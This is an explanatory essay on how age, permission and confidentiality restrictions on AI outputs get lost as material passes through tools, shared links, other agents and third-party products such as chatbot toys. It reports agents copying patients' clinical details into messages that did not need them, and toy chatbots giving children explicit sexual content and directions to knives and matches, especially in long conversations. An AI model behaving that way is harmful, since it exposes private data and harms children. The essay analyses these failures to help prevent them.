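# Keeping audience restrictions on AI outputs as they pass through tools, image generators, links and other agents

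## What does it mean for a restriction to depend on the audience?

An audience-dependent restriction is a rule that allows an AI output for some recipients and forbids it for others. A chatbot may show an adult a realistic picture of a deep burn but withhold it from a child. A hospital's assistant may give a test result to the patient's doctor but not to a visitor. Such rules, including film ratings and medical confidentiality, are much older than AI. They have become harder to enforce because AI outputs pass between systems and people. For example, a chatbot sends a request to an image generator, a user posts the result as a link, and an agent (an AI program that carries out tasks by operating other software) opens the link and rewrites the page for someone else. The check usually applies to the person who made the request, but others may see the result.

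### The rule as a function

A restriction is a function *f* that takes the content *c*, the recipient *r* and the setting *s*, and returns "allow" or "forbid". It depends on the audience if, for some content in some setting, it returns different results for two recipients: f(c, r₁, s) ≠ f(c, r₂, s). The setting matters because one person can hold several roles. In *Privacy Conductor*, Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026) built an access gate for a clinic's documents. The gate lets a doctor open a chart while treating the patient, but refuses the same doctor acting in an administrative capacity.

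A universal ban is simpler because *r* and *s* drop out and only the content matters. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's written rules for how its models should behave, has contained both universal and audience-dependent rules. According to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version prohibited sexual content involving minors outright, even when a user supplied the material and wanted it transformed, but permitted erotica and gore in appropriate contexts. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) then added separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. A universal ban is easier to enforce, since a system can refuse to make the content at all. An audience-dependent rule allows the output for some people, so the rule can still be broken later if the output is passed to someone else.

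Most of these rules rest on one of four grounds:

- Age: ChatGPT's version for teenagers may reduce graphic violence or gore, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.
- Jurisdiction: an advertisement for a prescription drug may address the general public in the United States but not in the European Union.
- Permission: a nurse may read the chart of a patient in their care and not the chart of a patient on another ward.
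- Vetted status: a company may release working attack code to a security team whose credentials it has checked, and to nobody else.

The requester is the person or program that asks for an output, and the recipient is whoever receives or sees it. The function above takes the recipient as its input, but a system that checks the logged-in account, as ChatGPT's age check does, supplies the requester instead. These are the same only while the output stays on the requester's screen. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a design for privacy checks inside AI agents, says an agent fails when it discloses a sensitive fact to anyone outside the set of people allowed to have it, regardless of who asked. So an agent can answer the right person and still fail if it puts the answer in a group thread or a calendar entry that other people read.

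Rules also differ in what triggers them. A content-based rule, such as one that limits graphic images to adults, depends on what is in the output. A picture of an open wound is visibly graphic, so a program many steps later could in principle detect this and apply the rule again. A source-based rule, such as one that limits a patient's record to the care team, depends on where the information came from. The sentence "the wound reopened after nine days" could come from a textbook or a confidential chart, and a program can't tell which from the wording alone.

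Thornton and colleagues have the best measurements of a closely related gap. They asked six language models, in seven configurations, to label 105 synthetic clinical documents, and compared the results with a person's labels. The models matched the sensitivity category (clinical, financial, employment and so on) on 78 to 86% of documents, but matched the list of roles permitted to read the document on only 23 to 80%. GPT-5.4 was the best at the category and the worst at the list. Part of the gap arises because the category was easier to label, since the models could see the document's type, which almost determined the category. A single annotator also wrote the reference labels, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable disagreement. The models' labels were also inconsistent. When the researchers repeated an identical request five times, between 13 and 124 of 2,520 access decisions changed,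 depending on the configuration, and taking a majority vote over the five runs did not reliably help. The natural explanation, which Thornton and colleagues also give, is that a document's content does not determine who may read it. Somebody has to decide that, and the decision has to accompany the document.

### Contextual integrity

The usual vocabulary for such decisions comes from privacy theory. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed contextual integrity to explain what is wrong with public surveillance, which older theories of privacy handled badly. It holds that a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting. The goal is not secrecy, since a patient's diagnosis should reach the doctor, though not the patient's employer.

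*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes an information flow by five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the information type, and the transmission principle (the terms on which the information passes). Consent and confidentiality are examples of transmission principles. Judging whether a flow is appropriate requires specifying all five parameters. In survey experiments that Nissenbaum cites, different people interpreted the same description differently when it left some of them out. When a nurse opens a chart, the sender is the hospital's record system, the recipient is a member of the care team, the subject is the patient, the type is clinical history, and the principle is confidential use for treatment. If the recipient of the same chart were a stranger, the flow would be improper.

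Barth, Datta and colleagues (2006), in *Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, turned parts of the theory into temporal logic, a formal language that can express what must happen before or after an event. Their norms come in two kinds. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, explain how the kinds combine: a transmission is acceptable if at least one applicable positive norm permits it and it satisfies every applicable negative norm. In symbols,

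acceptable = (P₁ or P₂ or …) and N₁ and N₂ and …

HIPAA, the US law on health information, contains both kinds of norm. A positive norm allows a provider to disclose health information for treatment, and a negative norm requires the patient's authorization before most disclosures of psychotherapy notes. A provider who shares psychotherapy notes with a colleague for treatment satisfies the first norm but can still violate the second.

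In this formal version, Datta and colleagues define confidentiality as forbidding the recipient to pass the information on, so a norm attached to one transfer also governs the next. They also argue that a check at the moment of access cannot enforce every privacy rule, because some rules depend on a person's purpose or belief, or on something that must happen later. For example, HIPAA lets a hospital alert the police to a death if it suspects a crime, but no database field records that suspicion. Datta and colleagues therefore add audits after the fact. A machine-readable label on an AI output has the same limit, because marking a file "for treatment only" doesn't establish why someone opened it.

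Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity covers only personal information, which makes it narrower than the problem here. A picture of a wound invented by an image generator is not about any real person, so a rule that keeps it from children has no subject in Nissenbaum's sense. The theory fits source-based rules about patients exactly, but it applies to rules about gore only by analogy.

### The wound-care guide

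In this invented example, both kinds of rule apply to one document. A nurse asks a hospital's AI assistant for an illustrated guide to wound care. The assistant includes a passage from the record of one of the nurse's patients, which only that patient's care team may read. It calls an image generator for the illustrations, which are graphic and for adults only. The nurse shares a link to the guide, and a 15-year-old opens it. Later, another agent, working for someone outside the hospital, summarises the page.

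The nurse is an adult and a member of the care team, so the nurse correctly passes every check on the requester. The rules can still be lost at any of eight hops. A hop is one transfer of material from one component, product or person to the next.

| Hop | What moves | How a rule can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Record system to assistant | The patient's wound history | The text enters the model's working context without the note that limits it to the care team |
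| Assistant to image generator | A written request for pictures | The request describes a wound and omits who will see it; it may also include details from the record |
| Image generator to assistant | The finished pictures | The files come back with no adults-only mark |
| Assistant to nurse | The assembled guide | One document now holds material under two rules, with a place for neither |
| Nurse to link page | A copy of the guide | The link opens for anyone who has it |
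| Link page to 15-year-old | The pictures and the passage | The page has no information about the visitor's age or job |
| Link page to summarising agent | The text of the guide | The agent takes in the words and drops any label attached to the file |
| Summarising agent to its reader | A short summary | The patient's details reappear in new words, unlabelled |

Benchmarks have begun to check the steps inside such chains. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models from OpenAI and Anthropic 62 office and household tasks on behalf of a fictional user, Emma, and judged every transfer by the five parameters. In one task, Emma wants her manager to know that she is ill, and her calendar returns a fertility appointment along with the meetings she will miss. Depending on the model, 24 to 40% of final messages leaked information. Counting every stage, 82 to 94% of scenarios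 contained at least one improper flow. The second range calls for caution because the sensitive data was planted where a careless agent would find it, another language model did the judging, and simple keyword matching gave lower figures (53% instead of 82% for GPT-5). In many of the violations, a tool returned too much to the agent, which is different from a stranger reading it. Still, checking only the final message would have missed most of the violations.

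*ToolPrivacyBench* (2026), which tests agents that work with several tools, reports a case much like that of the summarising agent. In a healthcare task, the model called the right tools and finished the job, but it copied clinical and payment facts into an administrative handoff that did not need them. It treated whatever it had seen earlier in the task as available for later steps, and when it wrote free text, it no longer applied the limits on what the information could be used for.

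### Three places to enforce a rule

A system can enforce an audience-dependent rule before generating the output, each time the output passes to another tool or agent, or when the recipient views it. Enforcement at any of these points requires information about the recipient, the rule itself, and a component that applies it.

Before generation, the hospital is in a strong position because it knows the nurse, holds both rules, and runs the software. The gate that Thornton and colleagues built works at this point, between the language model and the documents. It checks the requester's role and assignment to the patient, and passes on only what the requester may see. When a person had written the labels, it decided all 2,520 test requests as its policy required. In the wound-care case, such a gate would let the passage through because the nurse is entitled to it, and would have no information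 about the 15-year-old. One remedy is to judge the whole route in advance. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) treats a release as proper only if every transfer along its planned downstream path is proper. The stricter of its two methods blocks an item at the start if any later recipient should not have it. This works for a route the software has planned, but no plan included the nurse's decision to share a link.

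Enforcement at each hop brings the check closer to the person who will see the material. The sharing tool has the information that the link would be public, but it could stop the nurse or remove the passage only if the assistant also passed along that the passage was confidential. Without that information, the request looks like ordinary document sharing. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) makes the same point about asking people to approve an agent's actions, since the information needed to judge an action may be elsewhere. Hops also cross between companies, and the hospital cannot make another company's software obey its labels.

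In principle, a system could check the right person only at the time of viewing, because the recipient isn't present before then. But the page may have no information about a visitor without an account. Every earlier step must also have passed the restriction along, and the viewer's software has to act on it.

### How losses compound

The adults-only rule has five hops to survive in the example: from the assistant to the image generator, back to the assistant, on to the nurse, to the link page, and to the 15-year-old. The care-team rule also has five on its way to the reader of the summary. Suppose that each hop keeps a label 90% of the time, independently of the others. The figure is an assumption chosen for the arithmetic, not a measurement. The share of labels that arrive is

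0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

or about 59%. For 95% of labels to arrive, each hop would have to keep about 99%.

Hops may not lose labels independently of one another. If each of five hops stripped the labels from a tenth of the original files, 90% of files would arrive labeled if every hop affected the same files, and 50% if each affected different ones. Real software is probably less uniform than either case, since a program tends to either keep a given kind of label every time or discard it every time. If four hops keep every label and one strips them all, the average survival rate per hop is 80%, but no labels arrive.

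Even when a label arrives, the software at the end may not act on it. If it acts on nine in ten of the labels it receives, the 59% falls to about 53%. The pictures might still be restricted without a label, because a program at the link page could recognise gore and ask the visitor's age. A program couldn't identify the patient's passage this way, because an unlabelled copy looks like any other paragraph about wounds.

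## How does a system learn who the recipient is?

A program needs evidence about who will see its output before it can withhold a picture from a child or a passage from a stranger. This evidence is usually indirect, such as an account, a device, a network address that suggests a country, or a contract with an employer. Any of these can point to the wrong person. For example, the account behind a talking AI toy may belong to a parent rather than the child using it. The methods also differ in when the check happens and whether the next program receives the result.

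### Estimating age from behaviour

ChatGPT starts with the age a user gives when signing up, then makes its own estimate. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings and safeguards for users aged 13 to 17. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reported that the company expected the worldwide rollout to take two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an account enters the teen version automatically if the user states an age in that range or the system estimates that the user is under 18. The estimate can override a stated date of birth, so a 14-year-old who signs up as a 25-year-old should still get the teen version if the system works.

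When the age-prediction rollout began in January 2026, OpenAI listed the signals behind the estimate: how long the account has existed, what times of day it is used, usage patterns over time, and the user's stated age. Its current help page adds the general topics of conversation. All of these except stated age are only correlates of age, so a night-shift nurse studying for an exam may look like a teenager with homework. In any system of this kind, catching more minors means restricting more adults. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would default to the under-18 experience when it was not confident about someone's age or had incomplete information.

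Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers can appeal through Persona, an outside company that verifies ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. It deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once someone has verified their age, ChatGPT stops predicting it. A selfie or ID is much better evidence of age than usage patterns, but the people with a reason to provide one are mostly adults who want the teen limits removed. A 14-year-old whose account is already treated as an adult's has no reason to appeal.

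The age estimate can also change in either direction. When ChatGPT identifies a teen account as belonging to someone 18 or older, it gives about a week's notice, then removes the teen protections and ends any link to a parent's account. Only the teenager can complete the age check, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. If the change happens too soon, a parent therefore can't correct it, and the teenager has little incentive to do so.

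OpenAI acknowledges on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The best available figure is from Wall Street Journal reporting, summarised in March 2026 by The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, that the system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. The same report put the number of under-18 users at about 100 million a week, which would mean roughly 12 million misclassified. The 12% figure predates ChatGPT for Teens, and the current rate may be quite different. OpenAI could also lower that rate by restricting more adults, so the share of adults misclassified as minors matters too. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system was placing some adults in teen mode, but user complaints don't show how often this happens.

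In a test after the launch, however, ChatGPT never moved the testers' accounts into the teen version, even when they said they were 13. Common Sense Media, a US group that rates media and technology for families, describes the test in its assessment *ChatGPT for Teens*. The testers posed as young adolescents on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, during and after school hours, they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 new chats, discussing puberty, locker combinations, summer camps and middle-school homework.

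The test used a small number of accounts in one part of the United States, and a week may be too short for a system that relies on usage over time. But OpenAI had said that incomplete information would lead to the under-18 default, and a short history is incomplete information. I would not infer a general failure rate from the test, but it is evidence against relying on that default.

In the same test, the chatbot's replies acknowledged that the user was 13, but the account kept its adult settings. The user's age either did not reach the part of the product that sets the protections or had no effect there. Audience information can evidently go unused within one company's software, before any link or outside tool is involved.

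OpenAI has extended its teen protections to its group chats, Atlas browser and Sora video app. But the protections still depend on whose account is being used, so they would not cover the 15-year-old who opens the nurse's link.

### An age bracket from the device

California's Digital Age Assurance Act collects the age on the device instead and gives it to apps. The legislature passed the original bill, AB 1043, in 2025 and amended it through AB 1856 in September 2026. The Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so there are no results from it yet. The final text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, sets up the following sequence:

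1. When someone sets up an account on a device, the operating system provider (Apple or Google, for example) must ask for the birth date or age of the device's primary user. The person answering is supposed to be an adult, or the parent or guardian of a child who will use it.
2. The operating system turns the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. An app's developer must request the bracket, from the operating system or the app store, when a user downloads and launches the app. App stores must request it too, and pass it to developers who ask.
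4. The developer must treat the bracket as the main indicator of the user's age, unless it has "clear and convincing" information of its own that the age is different.

Nobody has to verify the age entered at setup, so a false one will reach every app that requests it. Kelley Drye's *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, a law firm's guide to the 2025 version, contrasts this lack of verification with laws in Utah and Texas that require app stores to verify ages by commercially reasonable methods. Asking at setup still improves on a sign-up form because a parent may give the answer, which many apps then use.

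The rule about conflicting information could matter for chatbots. Suppose a phone sends ChatGPT the bracket for adults and the user then writes, as the testers did, "I am 13". The Act forbids a developer to wilfully disregard clear and convincing internal information. Its examples, which are not exhaustive, are ages that account holders supply for people using their accounts or subaccounts. The courts or the attorney general would have to decide whether a remark in a chat or an estimate from usage patterns also qualifies. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which run up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and $7,500 for an intentional one.

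The Act tightly limits sharing of the bracket. Operating systems may send only the minimum information it requires. Neither they nor developers may share the signal with a third party for a purpose the Act does not require, and nobody may request it without a legal duty to do so. These limits protect privacy but make the bracket hard to use further along an AI output's path.

Websites were the most disputed case. An April 2026 draft would have required browsers to send the age bracket to websites that must already verify ages by law. *AB 1856 (Wicks)* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that draft, records an objection from TechNet, a technology industry group, that online services have no uniform way to carry out such duties. The legislature later dropped the browser provisions. The final Act covers a website only if an app's developer controls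 it and the user has an account there that is tied to the app. If the 15-year-old opens the nurse's link in an ordinary browser, the page receives no age bracket, even though the phone may have the right one stored.

Tools are also mostly outside the Act, because its definition of an application excludes software components that are not themselves offered to consumers as stand-alone apps through an app store. A chatbot's app would receive the user's age bracket, but an image generator working behind it would not be entitled to request it. The Act does not settle whether the chatbot's developer could forward the bracket to another company's image generator, because it is unclear whether that counts as a purpose the Act requires. A cautious developer could send an instruction to avoid gore instead. The generator would then produce a suitable picture for this user without receiving the user's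 age.

The Act has no separate provision for AI agents. An agent that runs as a phone app would presumably receive the age bracket of the phone's primary user, who is usually the requester. An agent on a company's server may have no such device to supply a bracket, and neither kind would receive the age of a third person who reads its summary. The bracket can also describe the wrong person. A child who borrows a parent's tablet appears to be an adult, and the Act imposes no liability when someone other than the person the signal describes uses a shared device.

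Even if the link page received an age bracket, it would still have to establish that the pictures were for adults only, and the bracket would not help with the patient's passage.

### The privacy objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, welcomed the removal of the browser and website provisions in July 2026 but still considers the underlying law unconstitutional. It objects that the law makes operating systems and app stores collect everyone's age and sort people into age brackets, and that young people will then lose access to lawful speech. It had warned that extending these requirements to the web would worsen threats to speech, privacy and security.

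The law's supporters reply that apps receive only an age bracket, with no name, birth date or identity document. The Assembly committee compared this with the alternatives. Checking documents is more reliable than asking for a birth date, but people would have to send sensitive documents to potentially dozens of platforms, and many adolescents have no suitable ones. Estimating age from faces or behaviour requires extensive data collection, and the committee considered it unreliable near the ages that matter most. Kelley Drye illustrates the danger of site-by-site checks with a breach at the chat company Discord that exposed 70,000 photo IDs.

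I find this reply persuasive about identity documents, since a company can't leak an ID it never collected. It is less complete about age, because a bracket tells every developer that requests it whether the user is a child. The Act also lets developers repeat the request periodically to stay in compliance. If the device stores a birth date and updates the bracket on time, an app that checks often could see a user change brackets and infer roughly when they turned 13, 16 or 18.

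Sending less data also does not answer the objection about speech. EFF's description goes further than the text of the Act, which does not specify which content to block and, as Kelley Drye notes, leaves developers to decide how to respond under other laws. But a developer that faces penalties for mishandling children's accounts may well restrict more than those laws require, and a less revealing signal would not prevent that.

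### Vetting an organisation

Access to some material depends on the recipient's profession, which a company may check by vetting the employer. Anthropic took this approach in November 2026 when it released one underlying model in two versions. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. The check applies to the organisation and happens before the work that produces the restricted outputs.

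This kind of approval determines who may operate the model, but it doesn't identify who will eventually read the output. A security firm that uses the model to produce a working attack program may send the program to a client, store it where contractors can see it, or give it to another company's agent for testing. A contract can forbid some of these transfers, and the supplier can withdraw access from a firm that breaks the terms. But the contract binds only the people who signed it. A copy of the file doesn't include the contract's terms, and the next program to receive it can't tell from the code that it came from a vetted customer.

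Banning all onward sharing would be a poor remedy, because a security firm that finds a flaw usually needs to tell the software's maker, which may never have applied for access. The terms would have to make distinctions that the firm's original vetting doesn't. They would have to treat a description of the flaw, a demonstration that it is real and a ready-to-use attack program differently, and separate recipients who can repair the software from those who can't.

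Workplace permissions are more precise because they can name individual people and files. When ChatGPT's business version retrieves material from Google Drive or Microsoft's services, each user's existing permissions there still apply, according to an October 2026 release note from OpenAI. Checking whether the person asking may see a particular file fits a source-based rule much more closely than approving a whole company once or every year. Delegated identity tokens can extend the idea by letting an agent act with a particular user's rights. Both methods rely on the requester's permissions, though, so if a nurse forwards the answer to a colleague, nobody has checked whether the colleague may see it.

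### Applying the strictest member's limits

Group chats are harder because one output has several recipients. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced shared conversations in which people could talk to each other and to ChatGPT, and generate images. If anyone under 18 used the chat, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone in it. Parents could also turn group chats off.

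In the notation of the previous section, this policy amounts to a rule for a group *G*:

allow *c* for *G* only if f(c, r, s) = allow for every member *r* of *G*

I will call this the strictest-member rule. One teenager in a group of adults is enough to impose teen limits on graphic pictures for the whole group. The same rule would keep the patient's passage out of the chat unless every member belonged to the care team. OpenAI applied the rule only to age, but the same reasoning applies to any restriction on who may read something.

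The rule makes groups with several minors less likely to go unprotected, but groups of adults more likely to be restricted by mistake. The system reportedly classified minors as adults 12% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, a group with one minor would go unprotected 12% of the time, but a group with two only about 1.4% of the time (0.12²). If the system also wrongly treated 5% of adults as minors, a figure I made up for illustration, a group of ten adults would face teen limits about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). That is probably acceptable for graphic images, but it would be a more serious problem for a group of clinicians discussing injuries.

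A more basic problem is that membership can change. Suppose two adult nurses create a group chat in the morning and ask for realistic pictures of burns. Every member is an adult, so the rule allows the pictures. At noon a 15-year-old on a school placement joins through an invitation link. The rule now requires ChatGPT to reduce graphic content in its new answers, but the morning's pictures are already in the conversation. If the newcomer can scroll back, the group has broken the adults-only rule, even though ChatGPT followed it each time it generated an output.

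This case was realistic because ChatGPT copied a conversation into a new group chat when a user added someone, so new people could read a private exchange. Any member could share the invitation link. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention rechecking or hiding earlier messages when a minor joined. OpenAI's help page on the relevant setting, *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, describes safeguards on the chatbot's responses and warns that a changed setting may in some cases affect only new conversations, though the warning isn't specifically about group chats. Common Sense Media didn't test group chats, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI filtered the history in practice.

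The strictest-member rule is enough only if nobody who was outside the group at the time of the check can read the output later. To ensure this, the software could hide everything posted before a newcomer joined, but the newcomer would then miss the context. It could instead recheck the whole history whenever someone joins, which would work for gore but not for the patient's passage, unless a record of its source had stayed with it. Or it could assume from the start that a minor might join any chat with an open invitation, but this would restrict many all-adult groups.

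OpenAI has since closed this route for a different reason. It began retiring group chats on July 9, 2026, to simplify the product, according to *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Nobody can create a group chat or join an existing one any more, even with an old invitation link, but existing members can still see the messages, files and images in their chats. A member's age category can also still change. If ChatGPT reclassifies a supposed adult as 15, that member, like the student who joined at noon, can still see the earlier pictures.

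## What happens when the model reaches people through another company's product?

When someone uses ChatGPT directly, OpenAI can estimate their age from their account. It usually has no account for people who use its models inside another company's product. That company, a toy maker for example, buys access to the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The company that runs the model is the provider, the company that builds a product on it is the developer, and the person who uses the product is the end user.

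### What the provider receives

When a child asks a talking toy a question, the toy sends the speech over the internet, and the developer's software passes the words to the model's provider with its own instructions and a key that identifies the developer's account. The toy then plays the answer. The provider receives the request from the developer's program and has no record of the child who hears the answer. It learns about the child only from what the developer adds or the child happens to say.

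Developers can identify an end user to OpenAI with a field called `safety_identifier`. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, recommends the field but doesn't require it. A developer that uses it sends the same ID with every request from the same person. The field works for text and image requests, and live voice has an equivalent. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells developers to hash a username or email address, which turns it into a string that doesn't reveal the original. For people who haven't logged in, a developer can send a session ID instead.

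The ID is meant to trace abuse to one person, so that the developer's whole organisation is less likely to lose access because of one user's misuse. It can show that two requests came from the same user, but not how old that user is. OpenAI could in principle estimate age from the requests sent under one ID, much as it does in ChatGPT. A toy's single ID, though, might cover several siblings and a parent.

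Vercel's *Safety identifiers* explains how developers can also send the ID through an intermediary service, Vercel's gateway, when they call OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But the ID carries no age restriction. A developer can write "the user is five years old" in its instructions to the model, but this is ordinary text that the developer may omit and the model may not follow reliably.

### How PIRG tested the toys

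The best-documented failure of this arrangement is Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore-based company FoloToy. The U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested it for its annual toy-safety report. Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, bought four toys with built-in chatbots:

| Toy | Age range given by the seller | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Kumma, a teddy bear | None | OpenAI's GPT-4o by default; owners could choose others |
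| Curio's Grok, a stuffed rocket unrelated to xAI's chatbot | 3 to 12 | Unclear; Curio listed OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that might receive a child's data |
| Miko 3, a small robot on wheels | 5 to 10 | Unclear |
| Robot MINI, a plastic robot | None | ChatGPT, according to the seller |

Robot MINI couldn't hold an internet connection, so the researchers fully tested only Grok, Miko 3 and Kumma. They asked about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, in brief exchanges and in conversations of 10 minutes to an hour. For many of the tests, they set the user's age to 5 on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting.

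Early in a conversation, all three toys tended to dodge mature topics or refer the user to an adult, though Kumma often gave some information first. When Kumma ran on GPT-4o, it also told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. When they switched it to a model from Mistral, it explained how to light a match.

When running on GPT-4o, Kumma went much further in longer conversations, discussing sexual practices in detail and introducing explicit subjects that the researcher hadn't mentioned. Grok kept to clear limits even in long exchanges. Miko 3 retained little or nothing from one prompt to the next, so its conversations had less opportunity to drift.

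The adult researchers raised the first sexual topic themselves and sometimes persisted, and they accepted that a child was unlikely to ask the same questions. The toys' answers also varied between attempts. The tests therefore show that a product built for children could produce sexual material at length, but not how often a child would hear it. OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, so a developer that tested only short ones could easily have missed the problem.

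### Suspension, withdrawal and return

PIRG published its report on November 13, 2025. The next day it announced that OpenAI had suspended the developer for violating its policies, according to CNN's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). FoloToy told PIRG that it had temporarily stopped selling all its products and was conducting a company-wide safety audit.

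The bear was back on sale before the end of the month. In *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, Landymore quotes FoloToy describing the audit as a "full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement of our safety modules". The company said it had strengthened its content moderation and child-safety safeguards.

It is unclear which model the bear used after its return. AFP's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reported that FoloToy's website now named a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in the menu where owners choose a model, and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension. Neither company confirmed this.

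Landymore reported in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 in March 2026, but OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access remained revoked. FoloToy may have made a false claim, or it may have regained access through an account in another name. PIRG also raised the possibility that the bear used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. GPT-5.1 is not an open-weight model, so in that case the advertising would have been wrong. The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is correct, which is a problem for parents trying to find out what is in the toy.

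PIRG published a further report on AI toys on December 11, 2025. Combs (2025), covering that report, noted that FoloToy had changed the Kumma bear after its audit. PIRG ran a stronger test a year later, when it tried seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. Kumma now cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The bear seems to have improved, but the test doesn't show how much of that came from a new model and how much from FoloToy's own filters.

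Like Kumma, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo Smart AI Bunny gave sexually explicit answers and had filters that became less reliable as conversations continued. This was the bunny's second failure in two years. After the first, Alilo said it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the products PIRG had flagged. California is due to pause sales of chatbot toys for under-16s on January 1, according to the toynews-online.biz blog post *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026).

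### Where the age rule was lost

OpenAI had an age rule throughout. It told PIRG that nobody under 13 was permitted to use any of its models, and its usage policies required developers to "keep minors safe" and not expose them to age-inappropriate content. But OpenAI's agreement was with FoloToy, a business, so checking the customer would have found nothing wrong, just as checking the nurse finds nothing wrong with the wound-care guide.

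FoloToy was much better placed to apply the rule. It gave no age range for Kumma, but a company that sells a talking teddy bear can expect children to use it, and FoloToy's statement after the audit referred to child safety.

The model may have had some indication of its audience. On GPT-4o, Kumma advised the user to ask an adult for help finding knives, but also suggested looking in a kitchen drawer or a knife block. On Mistral's model, it called the user "little buddy" and said matches were for grown-ups, then gave the steps for lighting one. Outsiders cannot tell whether FoloToy had told the models that they were talking to a child or only to play a friendly bear. Either way, the supposed audience affected the tone of the answers far more than their content. The result resembles the ChatGPT test in which the chatbot acknowledged that a user was 13 while the account kept its adult settings.

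Curio's toy Grok is a partial comparison. If it also ran on an OpenAI model, as PIRG thought likely, the developer's own safeguards probably account for much of the difference between the two toys. That would support OpenAI's decision to make developers responsible for children's safety. But it would also mean that a child's protection depends on which developer made the toy, and OpenAI does little to check developers before giving them access.

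### Contract terms and suspension

PIRG examined those checks in a report dated March 2, 2026, by signing up for developer access at five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions" and wanted little more than an email address and a credit card number. Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers were still able to build a simulated teddy-bear chatbot on Anthropic's platform, as well as on OpenAI's and Google's, in under 15 minutes each.

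AI companies' terms on minors also differ, according to *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, NBC News Clone's rewritten copy of an NBC News story. Google bars developers from using its models in services directed at under-18s or likely to attract them, yet PIRG found five toys that claimed to use Google's models. More than 20 claimed to use OpenAI's. Some of these claims are doubtful, since a few sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products. Anthropic has additional rules for organisations whose products serve minors, but NBC found that developers who signed up as individuals never saw them. xAI's consumer terms exclude children under 13, but its business terms have no equivalent wording.

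OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every developer and that it takes action against those who break them. Anthropic said that developers must use age-appropriate safeguards and tell users that the product runs on AI. Google and xAI did not respond.

The Kumma case shows how a company can enforce its contract once somebody reports a violation. OpenAI announced the suspension within about a day of PIRG's report. But PIRG first had to buy the bear and talk to it for up to an hour, and OpenAI could withdraw only its own models. The instructions for lighting a match came from Mistral's models, which the suspension didn't affect. Vetting at sign-up could have led OpenAI to ask, before any bear used its models, how FoloToy would protect children.

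### Classifiers and developers' own safeguards

A provider can also run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as sexual or violent, on the requests and answers that pass through its systems, and OpenAI says it does. Classifiers are well suited to detecting Kumma's worst conversations because the explicit material was in the text. One of those conversations began with Peppa Pig, a cartoon for young children, so the full exchange gave good reason to suspect that the user was a child. Whatever monitoring OpenAI had in late 2025 did not stop these conversations.

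The question about knives is harder because an adult cooking in someone else's kitchen might ask the same thing, and "try the drawer" would be a good answer. A classifier given only the words would have to block both people or neither.

The developer can make this distinction because it knows what the product is for. OpenAI gives developers tools for detecting harmful content, though PIRG couldn't establish whether developers are required to use these tools. A provider could also supply a written safety policy for children's products, with test conversations that developers must run before launch. An hour of testing would probably have exposed the problem with Kumma, and the bear's better performance in 2026 suggests that FoloToy was able to fix it.

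Safeguards added by developers often fall short. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that 27% of the outputs it tested from three AI toys were inappropriate for children, despite the toys' guardrails. One of the three, Miko 3, had been among the more cautious toys in PIRG's tests.

### A required audience field

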